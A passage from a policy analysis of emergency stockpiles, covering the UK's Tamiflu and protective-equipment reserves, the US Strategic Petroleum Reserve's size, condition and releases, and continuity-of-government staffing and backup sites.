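A more basic problem with the purchase was uncertainty about the drug's benefits. *Access to clinical trial information and the stockpiling of Tamiflu* (2013), a report by Parliament's spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, found broad agreement that Tamiflu shortens the illness, but no consensus on whether it prevents serious complications and deaths. The stock made sense mainly if the drug kept people out of hospital or saved lives, since few governments would spend hundreds of millions of pounds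 just to shorten an illness slightly.

Much of the evidence on that question was unpublished. Researchers at Cochrane, a non-profit network that reviews medical evidence, spent years asking the manufacturer, Roche, for full reports of its trials. Roche agreed to release them in 2013, and PMLive reports that it made all 77 available. MPs on the Public Accounts Committee called the five-year delay "extremely concerning", according to Channel 4 News, and said it was still unclear whether regulators had seen the full results. The committee concluded in January 2014 that the size of the stockpile was based on judgement rather than evidence of how well antivirals work in a pandemic. Roche defended its data, and the industry's trade body denied that companies routinely withheld results.

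In the Cochrane review published that April, Jefferson and colleagues found that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours, from 7 days to 6.3. They found no reliable evidence that it reduced hospital admissions or serious complications. Taken as a preventive, it cut the risk of influenza with symptoms by about 55%. Its side effects included about one extra case of vomiting for every 22 adults treated.

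Defenders of the stockpile replied that these trials could hardly have shown an effect on deaths. Most of the volunteers were otherwise healthy people with seasonal influenza, who rarely die of it. Muthuri and colleagues (2014) instead pooled records of more than 29,000 patients admitted to hospital during the 2009 pandemic. Patients who received Tamiflu or a similar drug had 19% lower odds of dying than untreated patients, and those who received it within two days of falling ill had about half the odds.

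Observational studies like this can mislead because doctors decide who gets the drug. It will look less effective than it is if they give it to the sickest patients, and more effective if some patients die before anyone can treat them. Roche also helped pay for the study. The study is reasonable evidence that early treatment helps seriously ill people, but it can't establish how much.

In 2015, Dobson and colleagues published another reanalysis of Roche's trials, in which 0.6% of patients were admitted to hospital with Tamiflu and 1.7% without it. They counted only patients with confirmed influenza, while Cochrane counted everyone in the trials. Cochrane's approach is closer to ordinary practice, where doctors treat some people who turn out to have something else. But in a pandemic a much larger share of people with a fever would have influenza, so the difference between the two approaches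 would shrink.

The other defence was that the stock was insurance, worth buying even if the drug might not work. A rough calculation supports this up to a point. Spending £560 million over seven years comes to £80 million a year. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the stock has to prevent an average of 40 deaths a year to justify that spending. The century before COVID-19 had four influenza pandemics, in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, which suggests a yearly chance of about 4%. The stock would therefore need to prevent about 1,000 deaths per pandemic.

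That is about one in 800 of the deaths in the reasonable worst case. It would be 3% of the deaths in a pandemic like that of 1957, which killed roughly 33,000 people in England and Wales. But it is more than twice the number of pandemic deaths in Britain in 2009, when the virus turned out to be mild.

The insurance argument is therefore a good reason to hold some Tamiflu, since in a severe pandemic even a small effect on deaths would justify it. It is a weaker reason to hold enough for half the population. Patients would need the last few million courses only in the worst case, so under the stock formula those courses are worth much less than the first. Planners were also at least as unsure how much each course would help a patient as they were how likely a pandemic was.

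### What the warehouse contained

The stock of protective equipment didn't depend on disputed trials, and it was useful against COVID-19 too. The National Audit Office's *The supply of personal protective equipment (PPE) during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) compared the influenza requirement with the actual stock, including a smaller reserve the government had built up in case Britain left the European Union without a deal. It also calculated how long the stock would last at the rate of use the department estimated in April 2020. The last column of the table shows how long the full requirement would have lasted at the same rate.

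| Item | Influenza requirement (millions) | In stock, early 2020 (millions) | Days the stock would last | Days the full requirement would last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aprons | 160.6 | 107.2 | 7 | 10 |
| Eye protection | 26.1 | 25.7 | 9 | 9 |
| Gloves | 359.9 | 331.3 | 17 | 18 |
| Face masks | 153.9 | 156.8 | 41 | 40 |
| Respirators | 26.1 | 26.3 | 67 | 66 |
| Gowns | 19.3 | Almost none | 0 | 42 |

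On paper, the stock was close to what planners had required, except for gowns. Most of the shortage came from the requirement itself, since perfect management would have added only three days' supply of aprons and one day's supply of gloves.

The number of days is only a rough guide. The stock was for the whole United Kingdom and the other figures are for England, so the real position was worse than the table suggests. But the estimate of daily use was probably too high. It implied about 1.3 billion items a month, while the government sent out an average of about 500 million a month from March to July. Shortages held that second figure down, and hospitals and care homes also bought their own equipment, so the true need was probably between the two figures.

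The stockpile lacked gowns because the government was too slow to buy them. An expert group recommended buying them in June 2019, but the board that oversaw the stockpile didn't discuss the recommendation until October, and buying began only in February 2020. According to Hallett, adding a product to the stockpile typically took a year. On 21 April the national stock was down to 13,700 gowns, and officials estimated the country needed 454,500 a day.

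Many of the masks were past their expiry date. Most protective equipment has a shelf life of five years, and the government had bought much of it at around the same time, after the 2009 pandemic. Officials had to test and relabel 6 million respirators. Hallett reports that of 3.8 million masks held in England in January 2020, officials expected to confirm only 1.3 million as usable by April. Given the totals in the table, the 3.8 million must be only part of the stock. Wales had no high-grade respirators in date, and Northern Ireland had no eye protection by March.

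The goods were also hard to reach. England kept its whole stock in one warehouse in Merseyside, which an NHS director described to the Inquiry as "effectively a deep-freeze". Workers had to move whole pallets to other sites before they could break them up for delivery. The storage contract allowed four weeks from the declaration of a pandemic to distribute most of the stock.

Planners had meant to add to the stock during a pandemic through eight "just-in-time" contracts for 6.8 million respirators and 2.5 million pairs of safety glasses. The suppliers delivered 149,000 respirators, late, and no glasses. The contracts were cheaper than storage, and officials checked twice a year that the suppliers could fulfil them. They would have worked in a local emergency, but a pandemic raises demand everywhere at once, and foreign governments restricted exports.

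### What emergency buying cost

Between February and July 2020, the department ordered 32 billion items for £12.5 billion. The same goods would have cost £2.5 billion at 2019 prices. The price of a gown rose from 33p to £4.50, and the price of a respirator rose from 94p to £2.51.

It also ordered far too much. At the rate it was then sending equipment out, 32 billion items would have lasted about five years, which is as long as most of them keep. Hallett puts total spending by Britain's four governments at £14.9 billion and says that almost £10 billion of it was wasted. Some goods did not meet the required standards. The National Audit Office examined two contracts in which the department had agreed to pay £214 million for respirators with ear loops, although its own specification required head straps.

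Under the stock formula, the expected savings alone would have justified a much larger British stock of gowns, but not of respirators. Replacing a gown every five years costs 6.6p a year. With a 4% yearly chance of a pandemic and a crisis price of £4.50, storing one saves an average of 18p a year. The full requirement of 19.3 million gowns would have cost about £6 million in 2019 and about £87 million at 2020 prices. A respirator costs 19p a year to replace and saves only 10p, so the case for storing respirators depends on the infections they prevent.

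A stock large enough to meet the April 2020 estimate for 90 days would have contained about 4 billion items and needed roughly ten times the storage space. At 2019 prices, it would have cost around £340 million to buy and nearly £70 million a year to replace as it expired. The same goods cost about £1.2 billion at crisis prices, so with a 4% chance of a crisis each year, avoiding that purchase is worth £47 million a year. If a larger stock had also given officials time to buy more carefully and avoid a quarter of the waste, that would be worth another £100 million a year.

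The case for a much larger stock therefore depends mostly on preventing panic buying and protecting staff, and both benefits are hard to estimate. Employers linked 126 deaths and 8,152 cases among health and care workers to exposure at work, but the National Audit Office could not tell whether equipment had played a part in any of them.

### Whether influenza was the wrong scenario

In its first report, published in July 2024, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry blamed much of this on the planning method. NHS Providers' *UK Covid-19 public inquiry module 1 report* (2024) lists the flaws the Inquiry found in risk assessment, beginning with too much reliance on a single scenario, pandemic influenza. Planners had also concentrated on coping with the effects of a disease instead of stopping its spread. The Inquiry recommended replacing the single reasonable worst case with a wider range of scenarios.

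The method also caused trouble during the emergency. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* cites evidence from Mark Sedwill, who headed the civil service in 2020. He said the government was slow to act early on partly because it focused too much on how likely the reasonable worst case was.

Influenza was the right choice for anyone planning for a single scenario in 2015. Every pandemic of the previous century that spread easily through the air had been influenza. The SARS coronavirus of 2003 infected about 8,000 people worldwide before health authorities contained it, and MERS, a related virus, caused only limited outbreaks. The choice also suited COVID-19 better than it later seemed. The National Audit Office points out that the two diseases spread in similar ways and require the same types of equipment, although COVID-19 required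 much more of it.

The influenza plan assumed 820,000 deaths, far more than the 510,000 or so that modellers at Imperial College London estimated in March 2020 that COVID-19 would cause in Great Britain if nobody did anything to stop it. But government scientists had estimated in late February that COVID-19 could send 3.6 million people to hospital, nearly three times as many as influenza, and that patients would stay longer. Planners deciding how much equipment to stockpile needed the scenario that would use the most of it, which wasn't necessarily the deadliest.

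Officials should also have seen from the February estimate that the stock was too small. In mid-March they still believed it would meet most of the country's needs, and they concentrated on distributing it rather than buying much more.

The choice of influenza was justified, but some of the assumptions that set the quantities were too narrow even for influenza. Care homes would also have needed protective equipment in an influenza pandemic, and would have competed with hospitals to buy it. Hallett criticises the failure to allow for people spreading a disease before they have symptoms, even though such spread had happened in earlier epidemics. Adding a second scenario would probably not have corrected these mistakes if the planners had again stocked only for hospital patients with symptoms.

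### The stockpile since the pandemic

In its reply to the first report, the UK government announced a review of national resilience and set up a single Cabinet committee on the subject. It made a larger change in March 2026, when it replaced its 2011 influenza strategy with the *Pandemic preparedness strategy* (2026).

The new strategy has plans for five routes of infection: through the air, by touch, through sex or blood, through food and water, and by insects or other carriers. The government has raised its protective equipment targets for England to include social care and infections without symptoms. It also stockpiles influenza antivirals and has an advance purchase agreement for a pandemic influenza vaccine. The UK government (2026) says the strategy is backed by about £1 billion for health protection during the current spending period. That period ends in 2028–29 for day-to-day spending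 and a year later for capital, according to Pulse's *Government to invest £1bn as part of pandemic readiness strategy*. This money must support the whole strategy, including testing and surveillance.

To reduce waste, the department wants to supply hospitals from the stockpile wherever possible and replace what they use, an approach it calls "dynamic" stockpiling. As with American antibiotics, this works only if ordinary demand is large enough. In six months of 2019, the NHS's central buying organisation ordered 1.2 billion gloves, so hospitals could have used up the whole influenza requirement in about two months. But it ordered only 1.4 million respirators, and at that rate 26 million would last about nine years. Even if hospitals bought the same number again elsewhere, the respirators would be close to expiry by the time they were all used. Routine use has probably risen since the pandemic,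 but the products that matter most in an emergency are still likely to be the hardest to rotate.

In her report on procurement, published in July 2026, Hallett found that old problems had persisted. The stocks in England, Wales and Northern Ireland were below target in December 2024, June 2025 and September 2025. Adding a product still took about a year after a minister had approved it, and a delivery of gloves took about as long. The department had not committed to replacing goods even when they were within three months of expiry. Four boards and groups helped run the stockpile, and some of the planned improvements may not arrive until 2030.

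She recommended that within 12 months each government hold at least three months' supply for the entire health and care system, with almost no expired stock. She also recommended that ministers receive inspection reports at least once a year and that the governments publish them. The inspections would address the problem described by the health secretary, Matt Hancock, who told the Inquiry he had heard that Britain's preparations were among the best in the world and learned the stockpile's true condition only when he asked in February 2020.

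Three months is shorter than the old 15 weeks, but the stock would serve many more people. The rule is still based on a scenario, and the size of the stock depends on how much equipment planners expect people to use each day. England would need about 4 billion items at the daily rate the department estimated in April 2020, but 1.5 billion at the rate the department actually sent them out over the following months.

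The government said it would consider the Covid Inquiry's findings on procurement and respond in due course, according to Healthcare Management's *UK procurement unprepared for pandemic, Covid Inquiry finds* (2026). It took about six months to answer the Inquiry's March 2026 report on healthcare, and at the same pace it would reply on procurement in January 2027. A full account of Exercise Pegasus, a national pandemic exercise involving thousands of people, is due this winter. The exercise tested how the country would respond without immediate access to vaccines or treatments, when stored protective equipment would matter most.

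## The US oil reserve: a stockpile with no agreed size

British planners had written down how many masks and gowns they wanted, but neither Congress nor the Department of Energy has settled how much oil the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve should hold. The reserve, which the government keeps in caverns near the coasts of Texas and Louisiana, held 726.6 million barrels of crude at the end of 2009 and about 270.5 million on 27 November 2026.

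Congress authorised the reserve in 1975, after Arab producers had cut off oil sales to the United States. According to GAO's *Energy Security* (2026), American production was falling at the time, consumption was rising and the government controlled the domestic price, so the main fear was that fuel would physically run out. The law allowed for up to 1 billion barrels and set a first target of 500 million, about as much as the country had imported in the three consecutive months when imports were highest.

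Congress funded oil purchases for the reserve until 1994, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Strategic Petroleum Reserve*. From 2000 to 2009, companies drilling in the Gulf of Mexico supplied crude in place of some royalties. The U.S. Department of Energy's *SPR Quick Facts* puts the total investment at about $25.7 billion, including $5 billion for facilities, and the average price of the oil at $29.70 a barrel.

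### Storing oil in salt

Engineers made most of the caverns by pumping water into underground salt to dissolve it. The reserve uses 60 of them, thousands of feet down, at four sites. To release oil, operators pump river or lake water into the bottom of a cavern, and the oil, which floats on water, rises out through a well. To refill the cavern, they pump oil back in, which pushes out salt water that they have to inject deep underground or pipe out to sea. At its design rates, the reserve can release oil about six times faster than it can take it in.

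The incoming water also dissolves a little more of the cavern's walls. The designers allowed for five full drawdowns, or complete releases of a cavern's oil, so each release shortens the cavern's usable life.

The rate of release matters as much as the volume because an oil shortage is a daily shortfall. If a war removes 3 million barrels a day from the market, a reserve that can pump out 1 million a day replaces a third of the loss. A stock of 700 million barrels would last longer than one of 200 million, but it wouldn't replace any more of the loss each day.

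The department requires the reserve to start delivering oil within 13 days of a presidential order and be able to sustain 4.4 million barrels a day for up to 90 days. That would use about 396 million barrels. Since the plans assume operators can remove at most 90% of a site's oil, the reserve would need to hold about 440 million barrels to meet the requirement. The stock in late November 2026 would last about 55 days at 4.4 million barrels a day, even with every pump working.

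### Ninety days of net imports

The best-known rule for sizing oil stocks comes from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which Western governments founded in 1974 to respond jointly to supply disruptions. Each member must have stocks equal to 90 days of its net imports in the previous year, and can count both government and private stocks. Oil trades on a world market, so a barrel released in Texas also lowers prices in Germany and Japan. The rule discourages countries from free-riding on this benefit by leaving the expense of stockpiling to others.

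Days of import cover equal a country's stock divided by its daily net imports, so the figure can change greatly while the stock hardly moves. In about 2012 the US government's 696 million barrels equalled 80 days of net imports, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. The Congressional Research Service's *Reconsidering the Strategic Petroleum Reserve* (2018) gives an average of 182 days for 2017. By the end of 2021 the reserve had shrunk to 595 million barrels, but the department counted this as 1,206 days of cover. Domestic drilling had reduced net imports to about half a million barrels a day by its measure.

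As net imports approach zero, the number of days of net imports that a given stock covers rises without limit, and the rule requires no stock at all from a net exporter. GAO treats the United States as a net exporter since 2020 and expects the exemption to last for the foreseeable future. But the price American drivers pay still depends on the world market, so a war in the Persian Gulf can raise it even if the country produces more oil than it uses. The United States also accounts for just over 40% of a joint release organised by the IEA, although it has no duty to hold emergency oil.

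### A model of avoided losses

An alternative is to compare the estimated economic damage the oil would prevent with the cost of holding it. *Economic Benefits of Alternative Configurations of the U.S. Strategic Petroleum Reserve* describes the model that Leiby, Bowman and colleagues used for the department's 2016 strategic review. The model ran 20,000 simulations of the years 2016 to 2040 for each of 16 combinations of oil prices, reserve sizes and loading facilities.

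In each run, supply disruptions occurred at random, with likelihoods based on a Stanford University group's assessment of unstable oil-producing regions. The model subtracted the lost supply that spare wells elsewhere and lower consumption would offset, then used emergency stocks to cover the rest. It converted any remaining shortage into a price rise, and the price rise into lost economic output. The results depended heavily on how much people cut their oil use when the price rises and how much a price rise harms the US economy.

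Leiby and colleagues estimated that emergency stocks would save the US economy $281 billion to $329 billion under the government's main oil market forecast, with future benefits discounted at 7% a year. If oil prices were low, they estimated savings of $386 billion to $437 billion, because cheap oil would discourage American drilling and increase imports from unstable regions.

Those totals are a poor guide to how many barrels to hold. They include the benefit from other countries' stocks and would be up to two-thirds lower without it. They also compare having stocks with having none, whereas Congress has to choose between a larger and a smaller reserve. Under the main forecast, the best and worst combinations differed by only $48 billion. However, Leiby and colleagues concluded that a reserve below about 530 million barrels could provide meaningfully less benefit.

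The result for the rate of release was clearer. Improving the docks where tankers load, at a cost of up to $1.2 billion, would add between $5.5 billion and $9 billion to the expected benefit. In about 5% of the simulations, it added $40 billion or more.

The forecasts behind the model date from 2015, and the country has since stopped being a net importer. GAO's *Strategic Petroleum Reserve* (2018) had already criticised the department's review for giving too little weight to falling imports and growing private stocks. The department finished a further analysis of a wide range of sizes in 2022 but still hasn't adopted a target size.

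A simpler calculation shows why the question is so hard for a net exporter. Oil doesn't expire, so the main cost of holding it is the interest on its purchase price. At $80 a barrel and 4% interest, that is $3.20 a year. If an emergency that needs the last barrel in the reserve comes once in 20 years, releasing that barrel has to provide $64 of benefit beyond its sale price or replacement cost to justify holding it.

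Americans use about 20 million barrels of oil a day. If releasing 1 million barrels a day lowers the price by $1 a barrel, American buyers save $20 million a day, or $20 for every barrel released. A fall of slightly more than $3 would therefore be enough. When the country imported much of its oil, a good part of that saving came at the expense of foreign producers. Now nearly all of it comes at the expense of American producers, so most of the gain cancels out for the country as a whole. The country still benefits from avoiding a sudden economic shock, but that benefit is much harder to measure.

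### Oil as a source of revenue

Crude oil is much easier to sell than surplus anthrax vaccine, and Congress has used the reserve to raise money. In the 1990s it ordered the sale of 28.1 million barrels, partly to reduce the deficit. From fiscal 2017 to 2023 it ordered sales every year, totalling 21.8 million barrels to pay for repairs to the reserve and 119.1 million for other federal programmes. These sales bring in money immediately, but the budget doesn't record the lost protection.

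The table shows the stock at several points since the government began keeping weekly records.

| Date | Million barrels | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| August 1982 | 270.5 | First weekly record, while the reserve was filling |
| December 2009 | 726.6 | Highest level ever |
| March 2018 | 665 | Release during the Libyan war in 2011, then the first sales for revenue |
| December 2021 | 595 | More sales for revenue |
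| July 2023 | 347 | Release of 180 million barrels after Russia invaded Ukraine, and further sales |
| February 2026 | 415 | Partial refill |
| August 2026 | 287 | Loans to oil companies during the Iran war |
| 27 November 2026 | 270.5 | Further loans |

The February figure is from Fox Business' *Oil in US Strategic Petroleum Reserve falls to lowest level since 1983*. Jeles (2026), in *US strategic petroleum reserve nears 1982 record low amid global oil-market pressures*, gives the exact November level as 270.458 million barrels. This was about 3,000 barrels above the lowest weekly figure on record. That record low dates from the start of the weekly series, as Raw Story's *Trump drains emergency stockpile as experts shoot down his 'for nothing' fix* (2026) explains. The reserve had held less oil in every earlier year, starting with 412,000 barrels in 1977.

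After the large release in 2022, Congress cancelled planned sales of 140 million barrels. In exchange, it took back $10.4 billion that the reserve had earned that year and could have used to buy more oil. That was about $74 for each barrel the reserve no longer had to sell.

In 2025 the new administration wanted to fill the reserve to its practical limit of about 680 million barrels, which the department expected to cost around $20 billion. Congress provided $171 million, enough for about 2 million barrels. As of May 2026, existing laws still required the department to sell another 92.6 million barrels by 2031.

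### What the auditors found in 2026

The 2026 audit is mostly about the equipment. In 2014 the department found that much of it was past its 25-year design life and that tight budgets had led managers to postpone maintenance for 15 years. In 2015 Congress let the department sell up to $2 billion of oil to modernise the sites. The department approved the main project in 2016, at a cost of $750 million to $1.4 billion, and expected to finish it between 2022 and 2024.

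The project will now use the whole $1.4 billion and run until at least early 2028, for much less work than planned. To stay within the limit, the department dropped West Hackberry, one of the four sites. The pandemic and the 2022 release caused some of the delay, but the contractor also fitted valve controls too high to reach without a ladder and used the wrong paint inside a large brine tank. The department now pays to store tens of millions of dollars' worth of equipment that it bought for work it later cancelled.

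GAO compared what each site could do around the end of 2025 with its authorised capacity and design rates. Each pair in the table gives the actual figure first. Rates are in millions of barrels a day.

| Site | Oil stored (million barrels) | Rate of release | Rate of filling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryan Mound, Texas | 184 of 247 | 1.50 of 1.50 | 0.225 of 0.225 |
| Big Hill, Texas | 90 of 170 | 0 of 1.10 | 0 of 0.225 |
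| West Hackberry, Louisiana | 88 of 220 | 0.75 of 1.30 | 0.110 of 0.225 |
| Bayou Choctaw, Louisiana | 51 of 76 | 0.45 of 0.515 | 0.105 of 0.110 |
| All four | 413 of 714 | 2.70 of 4.415 | 0.440 of 0.785 |

The construction work had shut down Big Hill, and the department expected it to operate again sometime in 2026. Low stocks were limiting West Hackberry and Bayou Choctaw even before the government released another third of the oil. A half-empty reserve may therefore deliver oil more slowly as well as run out sooner.

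Less than 2.7 million barrels a day might have reached buyers. Bryan Mound could pump 1.5 million, but the pipelines and docks it depends on had room for only about 1 million because they were also carrying domestic oil. Adding up the lower of the pumping and transport limits at each site gives about 2.2 million, half the design rate. In a physical shortage, the pipelines would carry less commercial oil and have more room for the government's.

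The department's technical advisers worry more about the wells than the caverns. Oil and gas wells normally last 20 to 30 years, and the second-newest well in the reserve is 38 years old. At Big Hill, more than 70% of the wells have moderately or severely deformed linings. A well at Bryan Mound failed without warning in May 2024, losing up to 400,000 barrels. Most caverns at West Hackberry have only one well, so if it fails, nobody can reach the oil. The cancelled work there included drilling second wells.

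Some of the oil also needs treatment because it warms underground and gives off flammable and toxic gases at the surface, particularly in summer. The department had planned a plant to remove the gas but cut it from the project after buying some of the parts. In 2023 its specialists found that seven of the reserve's eight streams of oil (each site has a low-sulphur and a high-sulphur stream) could not reach their maximum rates because of the gas or because stocks were too low.

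The department estimates that clearing the backlog of major maintenance would cost $230 million. From 2014 to 2025 it spent an average of about $11 million a year on this work outside the modernisation project. At that pace the backlog would take 21 years to clear, with no money left for new problems. Officials told GAO that they were holding the equipment together with "Band-Aids". The offices that manage the reserve have also lost about a quarter of their 120 posts since January 2025.

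The sums are small for a reserve whose oil was worth more than $30 billion before the war, at $80 a barrel. Repairs don't change the number of barrels, the figure that newspapers and politicians watch. The American ventilators that stopped working when a maintenance contract lapsed had the same problem.

Deciding which repairs are worthwhile is hard without knowing how large the reserve should be. Filling it to capacity would require about $650 million of work on the equipment that takes in oil. A reserve half that size might not need all four sites. In 2021, when Congress was planning years of further sales, the Department of Energy studied closing or selling some of its storage. The department completed its last long-term review in 2016. It promised another by 2021 and has drafted several without finishing one. The requirement that the reserve be able to release 4.4 million barrels a day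 dates from 1996.

In 2018 GAO suggested that Congress set a long-range target for the reserve's size. A 2021 bill would have ordered a review of the options, but it never left a Senate committee, and GAO still listed the matter as open in February 2026. GAO wrote in 1979 that the best size was extremely hard to determine, but Congress could choose a defensible number without finding the ideal one. Even a rough target would stop Congress from ordering sales while the Energy Department is planning purchases.

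The department accepted all four of GAO's new recommendations, which include studying what the 2022 release showed about the equipment. It did such a study after a test sale of 5 million barrels in 2014, but not after releasing 180 million in 2022. GAO lists all four as open.

### Whether the government should have released the oil

The reserve's purpose has shifted since 1975. The Congressional Research Service's *Strategic Petroleum Reserve* (2019) says it had by then become mainly a tool for dealing with fuel supply disruptions from hurricanes and other domestic disasters. The releases of 2022 and 2026 were much larger, and both raised the question of whether the government was using the reserve properly or using up emergency protection to make petrol cheaper.

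In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, President Biden ordered the release of about 1 million barrels a day from the reserve for six months. Critics argued that the country had no physical shortage and that the reserve was for worse emergencies. But GAO counts softening price shocks as part of the reserve's modern role. The United States is now unlikely to run out of oil, so a reserve that the government could use only in a physical shortage might never be used.

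The 2026 release is harder to object to on those grounds. The Iran war caused the largest disruption to global oil supplies on record, according to ABC News' *US oil reserve hits 44-year-low amid Iran war, global energy shortage* (2026). In March, the IEA's members agreed to release 400 million barrels, their largest joint release ever, and the United States promised 172 million of them. The last batch, about 40 million barrels, went to oil companies under an agreement announced in late October (BNN Bloomberg, *Oil stocks in U.S. strategic petroleum reserve lowest since 1982*, 2026).

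The stronger criticism is that completing the release would leave only about 243 million barrels for the next emergency. The law doesn't allow the president to draw the reserve below 252 million barrels for a shortage less serious than a severe interruption, though the department can still lend oil. If the IEA called for another release as large as this year's and the United States again contributed 172 million barrels, only about 71 million would be left.

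Officials and outside experts disagree about whether the reserve could safely go that low. The Department of Energy considers 70 million barrels enough to manage the caverns. The Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *ENR Energy Affordability Monitor* reports that some experts put the generally accepted minimum at 250 million to 300 million. *America's Strategic Oil Reserve Hasn't Been This Low Since 1983* (Clemen, 2026) quotes Amos Hochstein, a former adviser to President Biden, calling the lower figure "nonsense". The department replies that the caverns are always full, because water replaces the oil. That reasonably answers fears of a collapse, but GAO's figures show that low stocks were already slowing releases when the reserve held 413 million barrels, so the reserve probably needs much more oil to be useful than to keep the caverns safe.

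The government sold the 180 million barrels it released in 2022, and by February 2026 it had rebuilt the stock by only 68 million from its lowest point. It learned from this and made this year's release a loan. The companies have to return the oil with extra barrels (Peterson, 2026, *DOE has released 17.5 million barrels from the Strategic Petroleum Reserve*), and the Department of Energy expects to get back, within a year, about 20% more than it lent (Transport Topics, *U.S. Oil Reserve Hits 43-Year Low*). If that applies to all 172 million barrels, about 206 million will come back and the reserve will reach roughly 450 million, more than it held before the war.

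It would take 470 days to add 206 million barrels at the filling rate the sites could manage in December 2025, or about 310 days if Big Hill were also filling at its full rate. The loans therefore seem a sensible way to use the reserve, though another crisis could come before the oil is returned.

Nobody can observe what prices would have been without the releases, so their effect is uncertain. In July 2022 the US Treasury estimated that releases by America and its partners had together lowered petrol prices by 17 to 42 cents a gallon. That is about $7 to $18 a barrel, easily enough to pass the test of slightly over $3 for each million barrels released a day. But the Treasury was assessing its own government's policy, and any such estimate depends on assumptions about how buyers, traders and other producers respond. For instance, if traders store some of the released oil, the price falls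 by less.

Prices in 2026 don't settle the matter either. American petrol fell from more than $4 a gallon in early September to about $3.50 at the end of November, but news about the war was moving the price too. The early releases were also small, averaging half a million barrels a day over the first five weeks, about a ninth of the reserve's design rate.

On balance, both releases were reasonable uses of the reserve, but the country weakened its position by selling 141 million barrels for revenue and then refilling slowly after 2022. If those barrels had stayed in the ground, the reserve would have held about 556 million at the start of the war and could have supplied the whole American share with 384 million left over.

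### Paying for stocks with a levy

Some other countries keep emergency oil out of the yearly budget. Britain requires its larger fuel suppliers to hold the stocks, which costs the government almost nothing because the companies pass the expense on to their customers. But the companies need some oil for everyday business anyway, so it can be hard to tell how much of the required stock is extra.

Germany gives the job to a separate public body, the Erdölbevorratungsverband (EBV), founded in 1978. Companies that refine or import petrol, diesel, heating oil or jet fuel must belong to it and pay a contribution on every tonne they sell in Germany. The EBV borrows to buy crude oil and finished fuels, and the contributions cover interest and storage. By law it must hold at least 90 days of net imports. If the government orders a release, the EBV offers the oil to its members and keeps the proceeds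 to repay its debts or buy replacements.

The charge is a fraction of a cent per litre, so few drivers know they are paying it. It is paid by the people who would suffer in a shortage, and it is collected every year without a vote. A finance minister would also find it difficult to divert, because the oil belongs to the EBV and backs its loans. The Dutch water boards have similar protection because they levy their own taxes. However, a body with a guaranteed income has less reason to economise, and legislators seldom have to ask whether the stock is still worth its cost.

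A levy in the United States would be small too. Americans use about 307 billion gallons of oil products a year. At $80 a barrel and 4% interest, financing 400 million barrels would cost about $1.3 billion a year, or 0.4 cents a gallon. Another tenth of a cent would raise enough in one year to cover the $230 million maintenance backlog.

GAO has asked Congress to consider a more limited change that would let the department keep part of the revenue from selling oil or leasing out storage. Repairs would then depend less on the annual budget, but if most of the money came from sales, the department would have to shrink the reserve to pay for its upkeep. A levy avoids that problem, but Congress would still have to choose a size, because the German rule of 90 days of net imports would require a net exporter to hold nothing.

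## Continuity of government: staff, sites and exercises for losing the capital

An oil reserve is useful only if someone with legal authority to open it is alive and can reach the people who run the pumps. Continuity planners prepare for emergencies in which there may be no such person because the capital is in ruins, cut off or too dangerous to enter. They try to preserve a lawful chain of command, so that there is always a president and a head of each department. They also try to maintain a short list of essential functions, such as commanding the armed forces, paying pensions and issuing storm warnings.

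The line of succession to the US presidency runs from the vice president to the Speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate and then the Cabinet. Nearly all of them work within a few kilometres of each other, so one Cabinet member stays away when the rest gather for the president's yearly address to Congress. Departments have their own lines of succession. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which writes the continuity rules for the executive branch, requires at least three successors for each leadership post. The most important departments must also include, where possible, one successor who works far from the others.

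### From essential functions to desks and beds

Continuity planners base the capacity they hold on a list of government functions. Under FEMA's *Federal Continuity Directive* (2024), each agency identifies the work it can't put off, decides how long each function can stop, and then counts the staff, equipment, records and sites it needs. Backup sites must be working within 12 hours of activation and be able to continue for at least 30 days, but some functions can't stop at all.

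FEMA's guidance already included the 12-hour and 30-day figures in 1999. They are conventions that apply to agencies with very different work. An agency that wants to know whether a faster recovery is worth paying for has to work that out itself.

Suppose an agency has 2,000 headquarters staff and pays benefits to 5 million people. It decides that research, inspections, new claims and speeches can wait a month, but three other functions can't. Covering one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or three people working 56 hours each. Covering it for 12 hours a day takes half as many hours.

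| Essential function | Longest acceptable interruption | Posts | Daily cover | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct the agency | None | 3 | 24 hours | 9 |
| Run and protect the payment system | None | 8 | 24 hours | 24 |
| Send payments and correct errors | 12 hours | 20 | 12 hours | 30 |
| Total | | 31 | | 63 |

The agency needs 31 desks and, if everyone has to leave the capital, 63 beds. It needs more than 63 names on its list, because some people will be hurt, unreachable or looking after their families. If 70% of those listed can come, a list of 90 will provide 63 people on average, but has nearly an even chance of providing fewer. Raising the list to 100 reduces the chance of a shortage to about 5%. That assumes people are absent independently of each other, which is optimistic for a disaster that closes the roads and keeps many of them away at once.

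Staff couldn't travel to another site in time to keep the first two functions running, so an office in another region has to take them over at once. FEMA calls this devolution. That office needs up to 33 trained people of its own. The agency also has to keep copies of its payment files elsewhere. If it copies them every night, a disaster in the late afternoon would destroy a day's corrections. The agency also needs at least two independent ways of reaching the Treasury, which makes payments for most federal agencies.

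The cost therefore depends largely on the length of the list. Adding one function with 20 daytime posts would raise the number of people required from 63 to 93.

FEMA distinguishes three kinds of backup site. A hot site runs day and night and can take over immediately, a warm site has the main equipment and can be ready within 12 hours, and a cold site is an unstaffed building where someone has to come and switch on the systems. If a hot site cost $5 million a year, a warm one cost $1 million, and the chance of losing the headquarters were 1% a year, the hot site would be justified only if the 12 hours saved were worth at least $400 million. They could easily be worth that much for a missile warning centre, but a warm site is enough for most agencies.

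### The Cold War bunkers

In the 1950s the United States built underground headquarters near Washington, including Raven Rock in Pennsylvania for the military and Mount Weather in Virginia for civilian leaders. Congress got a bunker beneath a new wing of the Greenbrier, a luxury hotel in West Virginia. The bunker had about 1,100 beds, a meeting hall for each chamber and steel blast doors. It reportedly cost $14 million, roughly $150 million in today's money. A small team maintained it for three decades while posing as the hotel's television repairmen.

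The Greenbrier is about 400 kilometres from Washington. When engineers began work in the late 1950s, planners could expect several hours' warning of an attack by Soviet bombers. Within a few years the main threat was missiles, which could arrive in half an hour or less. The bunker could still have been useful, but only if Congress had left Washington during a crisis, before any launch.

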